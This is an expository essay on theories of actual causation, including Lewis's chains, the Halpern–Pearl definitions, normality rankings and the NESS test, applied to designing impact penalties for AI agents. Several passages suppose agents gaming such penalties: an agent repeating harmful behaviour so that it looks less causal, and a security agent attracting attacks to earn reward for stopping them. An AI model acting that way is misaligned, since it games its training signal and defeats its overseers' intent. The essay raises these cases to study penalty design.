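In an example from Collins and colleagues, Billy throws a baseball at a window and Suzy catches it. Her friend Sally is standing behind her and would have caught it if Suzy hadn't. Many people still say that Suzy saved the window. If a high, thick brick wall stood there instead of Sally, it would be much more tempting to say that Suzy prevented nothing, because the window was never in danger.

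The conclusion is even more attractive as a claim about penalties. If an action makes no difference to the harm, forbidding it prevents no harm and loses any benefit the action had.

A user asks a chatbot how a pin-tumbler lock works. If the chatbot refuses, the user can spend twenty minutes finding a book in any library and learn the same things. A penalty close to zero for answering seems right, in line with Anthropic's constitution. But a low penalty doesn't imply that the chatbot had no effect, because the user did learn about locks from the chatbot, even though they would otherwise have learned about them from a book.

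The other sources of the information also matter. Information in a library book remains available whatever chatbots do. But if the only other sources are nine more chatbots, each of the ten can treat its own answer as harmless because the other nine could give it. As in the backup-agent problem, this reasoning would let all ten answer a question that none of them should.

If a thief steals a man's wallet just before a second thief would have stolen it, the man ends up no poorer than he would have been anyway. An impact penalty with the inaction baseline would apply to the first thief only for the few moments in which the man would otherwise still have had his wallet, and would not apply to the second thief, who took nothing. This result is clearly wrong, and thieves could exploit the rule by working in pairs. The result would be just as wrong for an AI agent that emptied someone's bank account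 a minute before a scammer would have.

The lock and the wallet have the same counterfactual structure, so the but-for test can't explain why we treat them differently. We treat them differently because we are asking what a refusal would achieve in the lock case and who took the wallet in the wallet case. Refusing would achieve very little, but that kind of answer doesn't tell us who the thief was. An impact penalty has to address both questions, because training reinforces habits that the penalty discourages only weakly, and an agent shouldn't learn to rob people who are about to be robbed. A low counterfactual impact can be a good reason to permit an otherwise acceptable action, but it doesn't settle whose effect the result was.

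### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis wanted to say that the assassin who fired killed the dictator, while keeping dependence at the centre of his theory. He therefore looked for dependence at each step. The bullet in mid-air depends on the assassin's having taken aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already decided not to fire. So a chain of dependence connects the aiming to the death, although the death doesn't depend on the aiming directly.

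The cleanup agents show how this works in a structural causal model. Let $A = 1$ if agent A marks the folder and $B = 1$ if agent B is on duty. Let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be 1 if A and B send their delete commands, and $F = 1$ if the folder is deleted. In the early version,

$$C_A = A, \qquad C_B = B \times (1 - A), \qquad F = \max(C_A, C_B)$$

In the actual case, $A = B = 1$, so $C_A = 1$, $C_B = 0$ and $F = 1$. Setting $A$ to 0 gives $C_B = 1$, and the folder is still deleted. But if the mark stays in place and only $C_A$ is set to 0, B still sees the mark and sends nothing, so $F = 0$. The deletion therefore depends on A's command, which depends on A's mark. No such chain leads from B to the deletion, because B never sent its command.

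In the late version there are no marks. Let $A$ and $B$ now be 1 if the agents send their commands, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be 1 if those commands actually delete the folder:

$$H_A = A, \qquad H_B = B \times (1 - H_A), \qquad F = \max(H_A, H_B)$$

Setting $H_A$ to 0 gives $H_B = 1$, so the folder is deleted anyway. Adding more steps between A's command and the deletion doesn't change this. B's command fails only because the folder is already gone, so removing any step in A's process lets B's process finish. Similarly, the rock's being halfway to the bottle depends on Suzy's throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her rock, because Billy's is right behind it.

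Lewis's repair can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, describes two mafia bosses who each order a gunman to kill a police chief at a parade. One gunman, Sonny, gets there first and kills the chief before the other, Turk, arrives. If Sonny had shot and missed, the police would have rushed the chief to safety. The death therefore depends on Sonny's shot hitting, which completes the chain of dependence that Lewis's theory requires. But if the police would have ignored a miss and left the chief where he was for Turk to kill, the chain breaks. On Lewis's theory, the order to Sonny then no longer caused the death, although everything that actually happened is the same.

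Tracing chains of causes can also count too many things as causes. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, and could walk on because they ducked. If causation passes along every chain, the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking.

Lewis later tried other repairs. One was to imagine Suzy's throw without Billy, in which case the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from her throw to the shattering is the same when Billy is there, so Lewis proposed to count it as causal in both cases. This handles late preemption but has trouble with the sergeant's order, which would also have moved the soldiers if the major had kept quiet. In 2000 Lewis proposed that a cause influences whether, when and how its effect occurs. A slightly earlier throw by Suzy changes the shattering, and a slightly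 earlier throw by Billy doesn't, unless it is early enough to beat hers. But many things influence an effect in this way. In a case due to Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. On Lewis's later theory the rain is a cause of the February fire, and so is an AI agent that delayed the fire by turning on sprinklers.

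## The Halpern–Pearl definition of actual cause

Lewis's chains fail in the late cleanup case because agent B's command would have deleted the folder if A's hadn't. But B's command didn't delete anything. If we keep that fact fixed and imagine A never sent its command, the folder survives.

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, built a definition on this idea. They published it in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. Their first example is a house with two fires moving towards it. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives. The house would have burned without fire A, but its burning depends on fire A if we imagine that firefighters arrive after fire A and before fire B. However, its burning also depends on fire B if we imagine that nobody started fire A. The definition therefore needs a rule about which situations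 we may imagine, and each of the three versions uses a different rule.

### Three conditions

The candidate cause is a setting of one or more variables, $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$. The effect $\varphi$ is any statement that combines the values of variables with "and", "or" and "not". In a model $M$ and context $\vec{u}$, $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: Both happened, so $(M, \vec{u}) \models (\vec{X} = \vec{x}) \wedge \varphi$, where $\wedge$ means "and".
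- AC2: In some permitted situation, $\varphi$ would be false if $\vec{X}$ took a different value $\vec{x}'$.
- AC3: $\vec{X}$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Without AC3, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would also be a cause of it.

Because $\varphi$ can be any such statement, the definition can separate whether something happened from when it happened. For example, the AI agent delayed a forest fire from January to February by turning on sprinklers. The sprinklers are a cause of "there was a fire in February", since the fire would otherwise have come in January. They aren't a cause of "there was a fire in January or February", because there would have been one anyway. Halpern and Pearl give this answer for rain that delays a fire, and it is better than the answer from Lewis's later theory, that the rain simply caused the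 fire.

### How AC2 changed

To see what AC2 has to do, take Suzy and Billy, whose case has the same equations as that of the late cleanup agents. Let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, let $SH$ and $BH$ be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and let $BS$ be 1 if the bottle shatters:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \times (1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH)$$

Both throw and Suzy's rock gets there first, so $BH = 0$ and every other variable is 1.

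The original version splits the endogenous variables into two groups. The group $\vec{Z}$ contains $\vec{X}$ and, roughly, the process that leads from it to the effect, and $\vec{W}$ contains everything else. The first part of AC2 is a but-for test in which one may set $\vec{W}$ to any values $\vec{w}$, including values it didn't actually have. If we write $\neg$ for "not" and leave out the model and context, which don't change, the test is:

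$$[\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w},\; \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$$

Suzy's throw passes if we imagine that Billy didn't throw. But Billy's throw also passes if we imagine that Suzy didn't, so there is a second part. With $\vec{X}$ at its actual value and $\vec{W}$ at the imagined values, the effect must still occur, even if we return any of the variables in $\vec{Z}$ to their actual values $\vec{z}$:

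$$[\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w},\; \vec{Z}' \leftarrow \vec{z},\; \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}]\,\varphi \quad \text{for every } \vec{Z}' \subseteq \vec{Z}$$

This excludes Billy's throw as a cause. If he throws, Suzy doesn't, and $BH$ is set back to its actual value of 0, then neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl then found a case that the original version gets wrong. A prisoner dies if $A$ loads $B$'s gun and $B$ fires it, or if $C$ loads and fires his own gun, so $D = \max(A \times B,\, C)$. Suppose $A$ loads $B$'s gun, $B$ doesn't fire, and $C$ shoots the prisoner. If $B$ had fired and $C$ hadn't, the prisoner's death would have depended on whether $A$ loaded the gun. Under the original version, $A$ therefore caused the death by loading a gun that nobody fired.

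The updated version blocks this by strengthening the second part. The effect must still occur when only some of the variables in $\vec{W}$ take their imagined values:

$$[\vec{W}' \leftarrow \vec{w},\; \vec{Z}' \leftarrow \vec{z},\; \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}]\,\varphi \quad \text{for every } \vec{W}' \subseteq \vec{W},\ \vec{Z}' \subseteq \vec{Z}$$

If $C$ doesn't shoot and we leave $B$ alone, $B$ doesn't fire and the prisoner lives, so loading the gun is no longer a cause.

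But the updated version has trouble with bogus prevention, a case that Christopher Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a change of heart and doesn't poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. If the assassin had used the poison, survival would have depended on the antidote, so under both the original and updated versions the antidote is a cause of the survival. By the same reasoning, if an AI security agent adds a defense against an attack that nobody was planning, the defense is a cause of the network staying safe.

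Halpern and Hitchcock first dealt with this case by ranking situations by how normal they are. In 2015 Halpern changed AC2 itself. When people explain why Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, he observed, they point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit it and his missed. In the modified version one may therefore hold variables only at their actual values. The formula for the but-for test stays the same,

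$$[\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w},\; \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$$

but $\vec{w}$ must now be the values that $\vec{W}$ actually had, and $\vec{W}$ can be any set of other variables. This version needs no second part. If $\vec{X}$ and $\vec{W}$ both have their actual values, nothing has changed, so the effect occurs.

Since there was no poison, we can't suppose there was any when we test whether the antidote caused the victim's survival. The antidote therefore isn't a cause by itself, but it is part of one. The victim would die if we both removed the antidote and added poison, but not if we made only one of those changes, so the antidote and the absence of poison together form a minimal cause. Halpern finds this fairly reasonable but grants that intuitions may differ.

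The modified version does better with an example from Jonathan Livengood. A candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate also runs and gets no votes, the updated version counts the runner-up's two supporters as causes of the winner's victory. This is because it allows us to suppose that eight of the winner's supporters voted for the third candidate, which leaves the winner ahead by nine votes to eight. If one of the runner-up's supporters had also voted for the third candidate, there would have been a tie. The modified version doesn't allow us to move those eight votes, so the runner-up's supporters aren't causes.

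All three versions are still in use. For example, *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) sets them out for fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures combine to make a system fail.

Halpern proved that any single event that passes the ordinary but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition, because each version allows holding nothing fixed. He also proved that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two, so the modified version is the strictest.

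The first of these results implies that the email an agent sent one second late is an actual cause of the forest fire under every version of the definition, because the email passes the but-for test. The definition adds effects that the but-for test misses, as in cases with backups, but it doesn't remove any when the test finds too many.

### Suzy, Billy and the backup agent

Under the modified version, we can check Suzy's throw as follows:

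1. She threw and the bottle shattered, so AC1 holds.
2. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so we may hold $BH$ at 0. Now set $ST$ to 0. Suzy's rock doesn't hit, because $SH = ST$, and Billy's doesn't either, because we are holding $BH$ at 0. So $BS = \max(0, 0) = 0$, and AC2 holds.
3. The candidate is a single event, so there is nothing to remove, and AC3 holds.

To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we set $BT$ to 0. Suzy's rock still hits, because the equation for $SH$ doesn't involve Billy, and the bottle shatters. Holding other variables at their actual values can't change this, because the bottle would survive only if $SH = 0$, and her rock did hit. Billy's throw isn't part of a larger cause either, since Suzy's throw is a cause by itself and AC3 rules out adding his. These results depend on having variables for the hits, since a model with only the two throws treats Suzy and Billy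 alike.

By the same calculation, agent A caused the deletion in the late cleanup case and agent B didn't. The calculation for a backup agent is even shorter. Let $A = 1$ if the first agent does a task, let $B = 1$ if its backup does it, and let $O = 1$ if the task gets done. The backup acts only if the first agent doesn't:

$$B = 1 - A, \qquad O = \max(A, B)$$

| | $A$ | $B$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
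| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First agent idle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First agent idle, backup held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test uses only the second row, which shows no effect. The modified definition also allows the third row, so under that definition the first agent's action caused the outcome.

This removes much of the incentive to build a backup. Suppose an impact penalty covered everything an agent's actions actually caused, instead of everything that depended on them. If the agent built a backup in Round 1 and did its task itself in Round 2, it would still be penalized for doing the task. If it left the task to the backup, it would be penalized for building the backup, which caused the task to get done.

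The definition also avoids Lewis's verdict that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking by making the hiker duck. Let $R = 1$ if the boulder rolls, $D = 1$ if the hiker ducks, and $S = 1$ if the hiker keeps walking. The hiker ducks only because of the boulder, so $D = R$, and keeps walking if there is no boulder or if they duck, so $S = \max(1 - R,\, D)$. If we set $R$ to 0, the hiker keeps walking whether or not we hold $D$ fixed. So the boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to keep walking, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to keep walking.

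Halpern and Pearl use a hospital patient to make the same point. The patient has a nonfatal disease, and two doses of its medicine would kill him. A doctor gives him one dose on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor gives none. Monday's dose caused Tuesday's omission, and the omission is a cause of the patient being alive on Wednesday. But Monday's dose is not a cause of his being alive, because without it he would have had a single dose on Tuesday and lived.

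### When both agents act

Now suppose two agents both act and either action would have been enough to produce the outcome, so $A = B = 1$ and $O = \max(A, B)$. If we set $A$ to 0, the outcome still occurs, since $B$ is 1 whether we hold it fixed or not. The same happens if we set only $B$ to 0. If we set both to 0, the outcome doesn't occur. So under the modified version, only the pair is a cause, and each agent's action is part of it.

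Under the original and updated versions, each action is a cause by itself, because we may suppose that the other agent did nothing. Halpern sees merit in both answers. The older versions match the way people talk about arsonists, while the modified version distinguishes a fire that needed both matches from a fire that needed only one.

The distinction matters for a penalty. If the designer penalizes agents only for whole causes, two agents that duplicate each other's work both escape the penalty again, so it has to cover parts of causes. But then it also covers the bodyguard's antidote, which was part of a cause of the victim's survival. This happens because the bogus prevention case is formally identical to the case of the two agents. Let $A = 1$ if the coffee contains the antidote and $B = 1$ if it contains no poison. The victim survives if either is true, so the equation is $O = \max(A,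 B)$, and both variables are actually 1.

Some philosophers would reject the pair as well. In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther discusses a case from Carolina Sartorio. A train is heading for a person tied to the track, and on the way the track splits in two and rejoins. One man flips a switch that sends the train down the left-hand branch. Another repairs the right-hand branch, which had been impassable. Either act alone would have let the train through, and the person dies. Sartorio holds that the death was caused by the fact that at least one of the men acted, not by either act or by the two together. Günther extends the definition to allow causes of this "at least one" form.

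Both sides rely on the same comparison. To test whether the two acts together are a cause, the modified definition undoes both, and that is the situation in which "at least one of them acted" is false. The sides differ over whether the two men's acts should count as parts of the cause, and anyone who wants to hold the men responsible has a reason to count them.

Unequal contributions make a more troubling case. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company passes the but-for test. If it takes 50, each is part of a cause. If it takes 80, the first company is a cause and the second isn't part of one, because the first company's 100 kilograms were enough to kill the fish and the second's 60 were not. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat the second company as a contributor, and suggests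 handling this through degrees of responsibility and blame. Similarly, an AI agent that helps to overload a server would not be part of a cause if another agent had sent enough traffic to crash the server on its own and the first agent had not.

### A railway switch with the same equations

An engineer flips a railway switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin farther on, and the train arrives at its destination. Most people would say that flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive.

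In one model of this case, due to Ned Hall, $F = 1$ if the engineer flips the switch, $LT$ and $RT$ are 1 if the train takes the left or right track, and $O = 1$ if it arrives:

$$LT = 1 - F, \qquad RT = F, \qquad O = \max(LT, RT)$$

The train didn't take the left track, so we may hold $LT$ at 0. If we then set $F$ to 0, the train doesn't take the right track either, so it never arrives. Under all three versions, then, flipping the switch caused the train's arrival. The modified version gives the expected answer, that the flip isn't a cause, if the model uses other variables, such as one for which track the train takes or two for whether each track is blocked. But nothing is obviously wrong with Hall's model.

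Since $RT$ always equals $F$, we can drop it and write $O = \max(F, LT)$. Replacing $F$ with $A$ and $LT$ with $B$ gives the equations of the backup agent, with the same actual values. These equations also describe an office agent that sends a report through one mail server when a second would have delivered it equally well.

Another story by Hitchcock does too. This time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Let $A = 1$ if there is antidote and $B = 1$ if there is no poison. Again $B = 1 - A$, and the victim survives if either is 1. Under every version of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern concedes that none of the versions can handle this case on its own.

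Designers should care about that last case. Suppose a security agent's defences attract attackers who would otherwise have stayed away, and then stop them. If the agent earns reward for every attack it causes to fail, it has a reason to attract more attacks.

The backup agent, switch and unnecessary antidote examples have the same equations and the same actual values, so a definition that uses only these must classify all three the same way. Anyone who thinks that the first agent caused its outcome, but that the flip and the antidote didn't cause theirs, has to add information to the model.

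### Normality

Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. They require the witness, the situation in which the but-for test succeeds, to be at least as normal as what actually happened. In the witness for the railway switch, the engineer leaves the switch set to the left, but the train doesn't take the left track. Trains don't behave like this, so the flip is not a cause. In the witness for the unnecessary antidote, the assassin uses poison and there is no antidote. But in the story the assassin has decided against poison, so this situation isn't at least as normal as the actual one, and the bodyguard's precaution isn't even part of a cause.

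In the model with blocked tracks, the ranking doesn't resolve a case that Christoph Schumacher pointed out, where both tracks are blocked and the train fails to arrive. Under the original and updated versions, the flip is a cause, because the train would have arrived if the engineer had left the switch alone and the left track had been clear. The ranking doesn't exclude this verdict, because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified version does exclude it, because it doesn't allow the assumption that the left track is clear.

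It is also harder than it looks to rule out the switch as a cause while still counting the first agent as a cause in the backup example. The witness in the backup example is a situation in which neither agent acts, even though the backup's job is to step in. If a situation is normal when everything works as designed, this one is as abnormal as the vanishing train, so the first agent would not count as a cause of the result of its own work. To avoid this, we have to count an idle backup as normal, perhaps because doing nothing is the default for any agent, or because neither agent ought to have done the task.

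The second of these reasons brings values into the test. Suppose the task is to delete a customer's folder, and the agents send the same commands to the same server in both of the following cases. If the company forbids the deletion, a situation in which both agents leave the folder alone is more normal than the actual one, so the first agent caused the deletion. If the customer has a legal right to have the folder deleted, leaving it alone would break the law, so the first agent did not cause the deletion.

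This is a serious objection if we want causation to be a factual input to judgments of responsibility. To decide whether the agent did something wrong, an investigator might ask whether it caused the loss, but answering that would first require knowing what the agent ought to have done. The problem is just as bad for impact penalties, because designers turned to them to avoid specifying which outcomes are good.

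Defining normality as only what usually happens would make it a matter of fact, but one that depends partly on what the agents do. If the company's agents delete customers' folders every day, deletion is normal and a situation in which they all refrain is unusual. An agent in training could make its harmful behaviour look less like a cause by repeating it. A designer could fix the ranking according to what is usual before deployment, although there may be little relevant data about tasks that only AI agents perform. A ranking that includes values seems acceptable for deciding whom to blame, but a penalty that is supposed to be neutral can't use one.

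### Chance, belief and continuous change

The equations so far are deterministic, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) allows an equation to yield a set of possible values instead of one. An effect then depends on an event if it *might* have been different without that event. To find actual causes, Beckers removes certain arrows from the causal graph and treats the missing influence as chance. When he removes the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle might not have shattered, so her throw is a cause.

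Beckers justifies this by what causal claims are for, which is a better kind of argument than fitting a definition to intuitions about examples such as rock-throwing. People are often unsure of their model, and he argues that they should still regard these simpler models as possible. But "might" is a weak requirement. If a second AI agent might have done almost anything, a great many later events might have been different too.

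*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) separates the definition from structural equations. $A$ is a cause of $B$ if three conditions hold. First, $A$ and $B$ are both true. Second, there is some true statement $C$ such that $B$ would have been false if $A$ had been false and $C$ still true. Third, $A$ is minimal. For Suzy, $C$ is the statement that Billy's rock didn't hit. The definition works with Lewis's possible worlds, and $A$ can be a belief or an "at least one" statement like Sartorio's.

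The result depends on which statements may serve as $C$. For example, the statement "either Billy threw or the bottle didn't shatter" is true because Billy threw. If Billy had not thrown and this statement had remained true, the bottle would not have shattered. So if any true statement may serve as $C$, Billy's throw is a cause, and by the same argument so is everything else that happened. Halpern and Pass therefore define causation relative to a chosen language. If that language contains only conjunctions of facts about single variables, their definition agrees with the modified version.

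Continuous change raises a different problem, because an effect can begin at a moment when nobody does anything. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) uses the example of a nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees. The core heats by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has ruptured and by 100 if the cooling system has failed as well. Suppose the pipe ruptures and the cooling fails ten seconds later. The core passes 1,000 degrees 17 seconds after the rupture, although both failures happened earlier. Without the cooling failure, it would still have passed 1,000 degrees, but after 30 seconds.

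Khan and colleagues use the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about sequences of actions, instead of extending the Halpern–Pearl definition. They define the primary cause of an effect in two ways and prove them equivalent. One uses a but-for test that removes the cause along with any actions it preempted, which is the same remedy for backups in a different formal language.

### Finding the causes

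Even with a complete model, it can take a long time to find out whether an event is a cause. A direct search under the modified version tries every set of variables that one might hold fixed. With 30 other variables, there are $2^{30}$ such sets, or about a billion. Researchers have worked out how hard the problem is in the worst case:

| Version | Deciding whether a given setting is a cause |
|---|---|
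| Original | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Updated | $D_2^P$-complete |
| Modified | $D_1^P$-complete, or NP-complete if the setting involves one variable |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For AC2 in the modified version, the proof is the set of variables to hold fixed and the new value of the candidate cause. For AC3, a computer can instead quickly check a proof that the answer is *no*, namely a smaller cause. $D_1^P$ covers problems that combine one question of each kind.

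The older versions are harder because one must also check each imagined situation against the second part of AC2, which is itself a search over many sets. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could consult a perfect solver for NP problems, and $D_2^P$ is the corresponding combined class. Under the original version, but not the updated one, a minimal cause is always a single event, so AC3 adds no work.

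These results concern the worst case, and approximate methods can do much better on particular models. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) sample many sets of facts to hold fixed and average the results to score each candidate, instead of determining whether any set reveals that the effect depends on the candidate. They prove that under certain conditions the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. The scores agreed with the definition in all ten checks on a small artificial model. Sampling can still miss a cause that only a rare set reveals.

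Urbaniak and colleagues' method also gives more weight to some sets than to others. Suppose one person drops a lit match beside a fuel pump. Another drops one 200 feet from a petrol station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps. Both people caused a fire under the Halpern–Pearl definition. The method can give the second person a lower score, because a squirrel was unlikely to pass at that moment and the fire depended on it. This seems right, but the analyst chooses the weights, which raises the same question as the normality ranking did.

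Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, keep the yes-or-no definition and speed up the search for causes. Their basic algorithm starts by changing one variable at a time. It keeps the few changes that seem closest to preventing the effect, then tries changing one more variable, or holding one fixed, along with each. A second algorithm works backward from the effect, searching its direct causes first and then their direct causes.

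They tested both on a model of up to ten attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. With ten attackers the model has more than a hundred variables, far more than Woydt and colleagues' exact method could handle on random models. The backward search found every cause in an average of 1.23 seconds. In some settings it evaluated the model 99% fewer times than the basic algorithm. But this model suits the method, because each cause involves only one or two attackers.

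Reyd and colleagues also generated 300 small random models, with five to ten variables each. Given the correct causal graph, an exact version of the backward search found all the causes in every model. When the researchers added false arrows to the graph, the search still found all the causes but took longer. When they deleted up to one arrow into each variable, it found exactly the right causes in only 40% of the models, and when they deleted up to two, in 14%. An investigator who isn't sure whether one event could have influenced another should therefore include the arrow. The graph for an AI agent in an office will probably lack some arrows anyway, because nobody records every email that someone read before making a decision.

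## Causal production: tracing the process from action to effect

The Halpern–Pearl definition by itself can't distinguish the backup agent from the railway switch. Another approach traces the process that led from the action to the effect and ignores what would otherwise have happened. When agent A's command reached the server and removed a folder, that process was the same whether or not agent B's command was close behind. Causal production means bringing about an effect through such a process.

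Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), argues that production and counterfactual dependence are different relations, and that people use the word "cause" for both. The argument starts from five claims, each of which seems true:

- Dependence: if an event would not have happened without another, separate event, the other event is a cause of it.
- Omissions: the failure of something to happen can be a cause or an effect.
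- Transitivity: if $c$ caused $d$ and $d$ caused $e$, then $c$ caused $e$.
- Locality: a chain of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, connects every cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends only on what happens within it and on the laws of nature, and not on its surroundings.

Theories like Lewis's start from Dependence but need the other claims to handle cases with a backup cause. Lewis relied on Transitivity to trace a chain from the first assassin's aim to the dictator's death. Locality or Intrinsicness would help with Suzy and Billy, since only Suzy's rock followed a continuous path to the shattering, and it flew much as it would have if Billy had stayed at home.

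### Double prevention

In Hall's main example, Suzy is flying a bomber to its target during a war, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter plane. Billy shoots down a pilot called Enemy hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices the fight, and Suzy bombs the target. If Billy hadn't fired, Enemy would have shot Suzy down and prevented the bombing. This is double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

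By Dependence, Billy's shot caused the bombing. But no continuous chain of events leads from the shot to the bombing, so Locality implies that the shot didn't cause it. Hall argues that omissions, such as Enemy's not approaching Suzy and not firing at her, need not complete the chain. If these omissions are anywhere, they are where Enemy would have met her, and that place need not be on the route she actually flew, since she might have swerved to escape him.

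To bring in Intrinsicness, Hall adds that Enemy was waiting for orders when Billy shot him down. Suppose his base was about to order him to attack the nearest target, Suzy. Suppose instead it was about to order him home.

1. If the base was about to order an attack, the bombing depended on Billy's shot, so by Dependence the shot was a cause.
2. Billy's shot, Enemy's crash, Suzy's flight and the bombing are exactly the same if the base was about to order him home.
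3. By Intrinsicness, the shot was therefore a cause in that case too.
4. But an Enemy on his way home was no threat to Suzy, so the shot was not a cause.

One could avoid the contradiction by including the commanders' intentions in the process, which do differ. But then the intentions would be among the causes of the bombing, which Hall finds ridiculous, since the commanders were about to order an attack on the bomber.

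Transitivity fails in a simpler way. That morning an alarm clock woke Enemy. Without it he would have slept through his patrol, and Billy would have had nobody to shoot. The alarm therefore caused the shot, and the shot caused the bombing, so by Transitivity the alarm caused the bombing. But the alarm only created a danger to Suzy, which Billy then removed. The case of the boulder that made the hiker duck has the same structure. Hall derives the same three conflicts from Omissions, starting from Enemy's absence instead of Billy's shot.

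Hall concludes that all five claims are true, but of different relations. Dependence and Omissions hold for counterfactual dependence, while Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness hold for production. When Suzy broke the bottle, she produced the shattering, although it didn't depend on her throw. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, but he didn't help to produce it. The distinction also explains the case of the agent that delayed a forest fire from January to February by turning on sprinklers. The February fire depended on the sprinklers, because without them the fuel would have burned in January, but the sprinklers didn't help to produce the fire.

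The argument shows that Dependence and Omissions each conflict with each of the other three claims. Hall admits that this doesn't prove the five claims fall into exactly these two groups, and he treats the grouping as a working hypothesis.

Hall also argues that decisions should be based on dependence. Suppose a team is certain to win if one weak player stays on the bench, and will probably lose otherwise. If the player cares only about winning, they should stay on the bench, even though they could help produce a win only by playing. But people can also care about production for its own sake. If something awful is going to happen anyway, it may matter a great deal to someone that they have no part in it. A designer can reasonably want an AI agent to act as if it cared about having no part in it too, which is why it was unsatisfying to excuse the thief who took a wallet just before another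 thief would have.

### The NESS test

A penalty for production needs a definition that a computer can apply. Hall's definition starts with sets of events that would have been enough for the effect if nothing else had happened at the time. If there is exactly one smallest such set at every moment before the effect, its members are the producers, with some further conditions. When Billy throws too, there are two such sets, so Hall considers the case where Suzy throws alone and applies the same verdict to her throw here, because her rock's flight is nearly the same in both cases. Hall's definition doesn't specify how similar the two processes must be, and they can't be identical, because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's.

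In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright had proposed a related test, the NESS test, whose name is short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates it into structural causal models. A set of values is sufficient for $E = e$ if the equation for $E$ gives $e$ whatever values the remaining variables take. Then $C = c$ is a direct NESS cause of $E = e$ if there are other variables $\vec{W}$ with values $\vec{w}$ such that:

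- $C = c$ and $\vec{W} = \vec{w}$ both actually hold.
- Together they are sufficient for $E = e$.
- $\vec{W} = \vec{w}$ is not sufficient without $C = c$.

An event is a NESS cause of an effect if a chain of direct NESS causes connects them. For Suzy and Billy, the equations were $SH = ST$, $BH = BT \times (1 - SH)$ and $BS = \max(SH, BH)$. Suzy's throw is sufficient for her rock to hit, and the hit is sufficient for the bottle to shatter, so her throw is a NESS cause. Billy's throw could only act through $BH$, which is 0. Suzy's hit is sufficient by itself to make $BH$ 0, so Billy's throw isn't a necessary element of any set sufficient for that value, and it isn't a NESS cause of the shattering.

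*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) turns a version of the test into a logic program. The program is intended for an "ethical supervisor", a component that would check an AI agent's actions against moral rules. In the paper's example, automated agents run two factories, one making speakers and the other life-saving medicines, and waste from both reaches the same lake. Waste from either factory is enough to leave a village downstream without drinking water. If the speaker factory starts up a few hours earlier, its agent causes the loss and preempts the other. If they start together, both agents cause it. The program assumes that time moves in steps and that nothing happens by chance, assumptions that fit planning problems better than a setting such as an office.

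The formal NESS test is broader than Hall's production because a variable with the value 0 can be a link in the causal chain. Billy's shot sets the variable for Enemy's attack to 0, and the absence of an attack is a necessary element of a set sufficient for the bombing, so Billy's shot is a NESS cause of the bombing. Everything that passes the but-for test is also a NESS cause, including the email sent one second late.

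Because chains of NESS causes are transitive, the test again implies that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Beckers points out that the test also gives a bad result if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing then counts as a NESS cause of the shattering, because it left the bottle standing for Billy's rock to hit.

### Adding a counterfactual condition

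*A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2018) defines production with the same chains but adds the time of each event. A link counts only if the conditions it relies on were in place by the time its effect occurred. Suppose a model includes only whether each rock reached the bottle's location, and both did. Either arrival is sufficient for the bottle to shatter, so the NESS test makes both throws causes. Beckers and Vennekens exclude Billy's throw because his rock arrived after the bottle had shattered.

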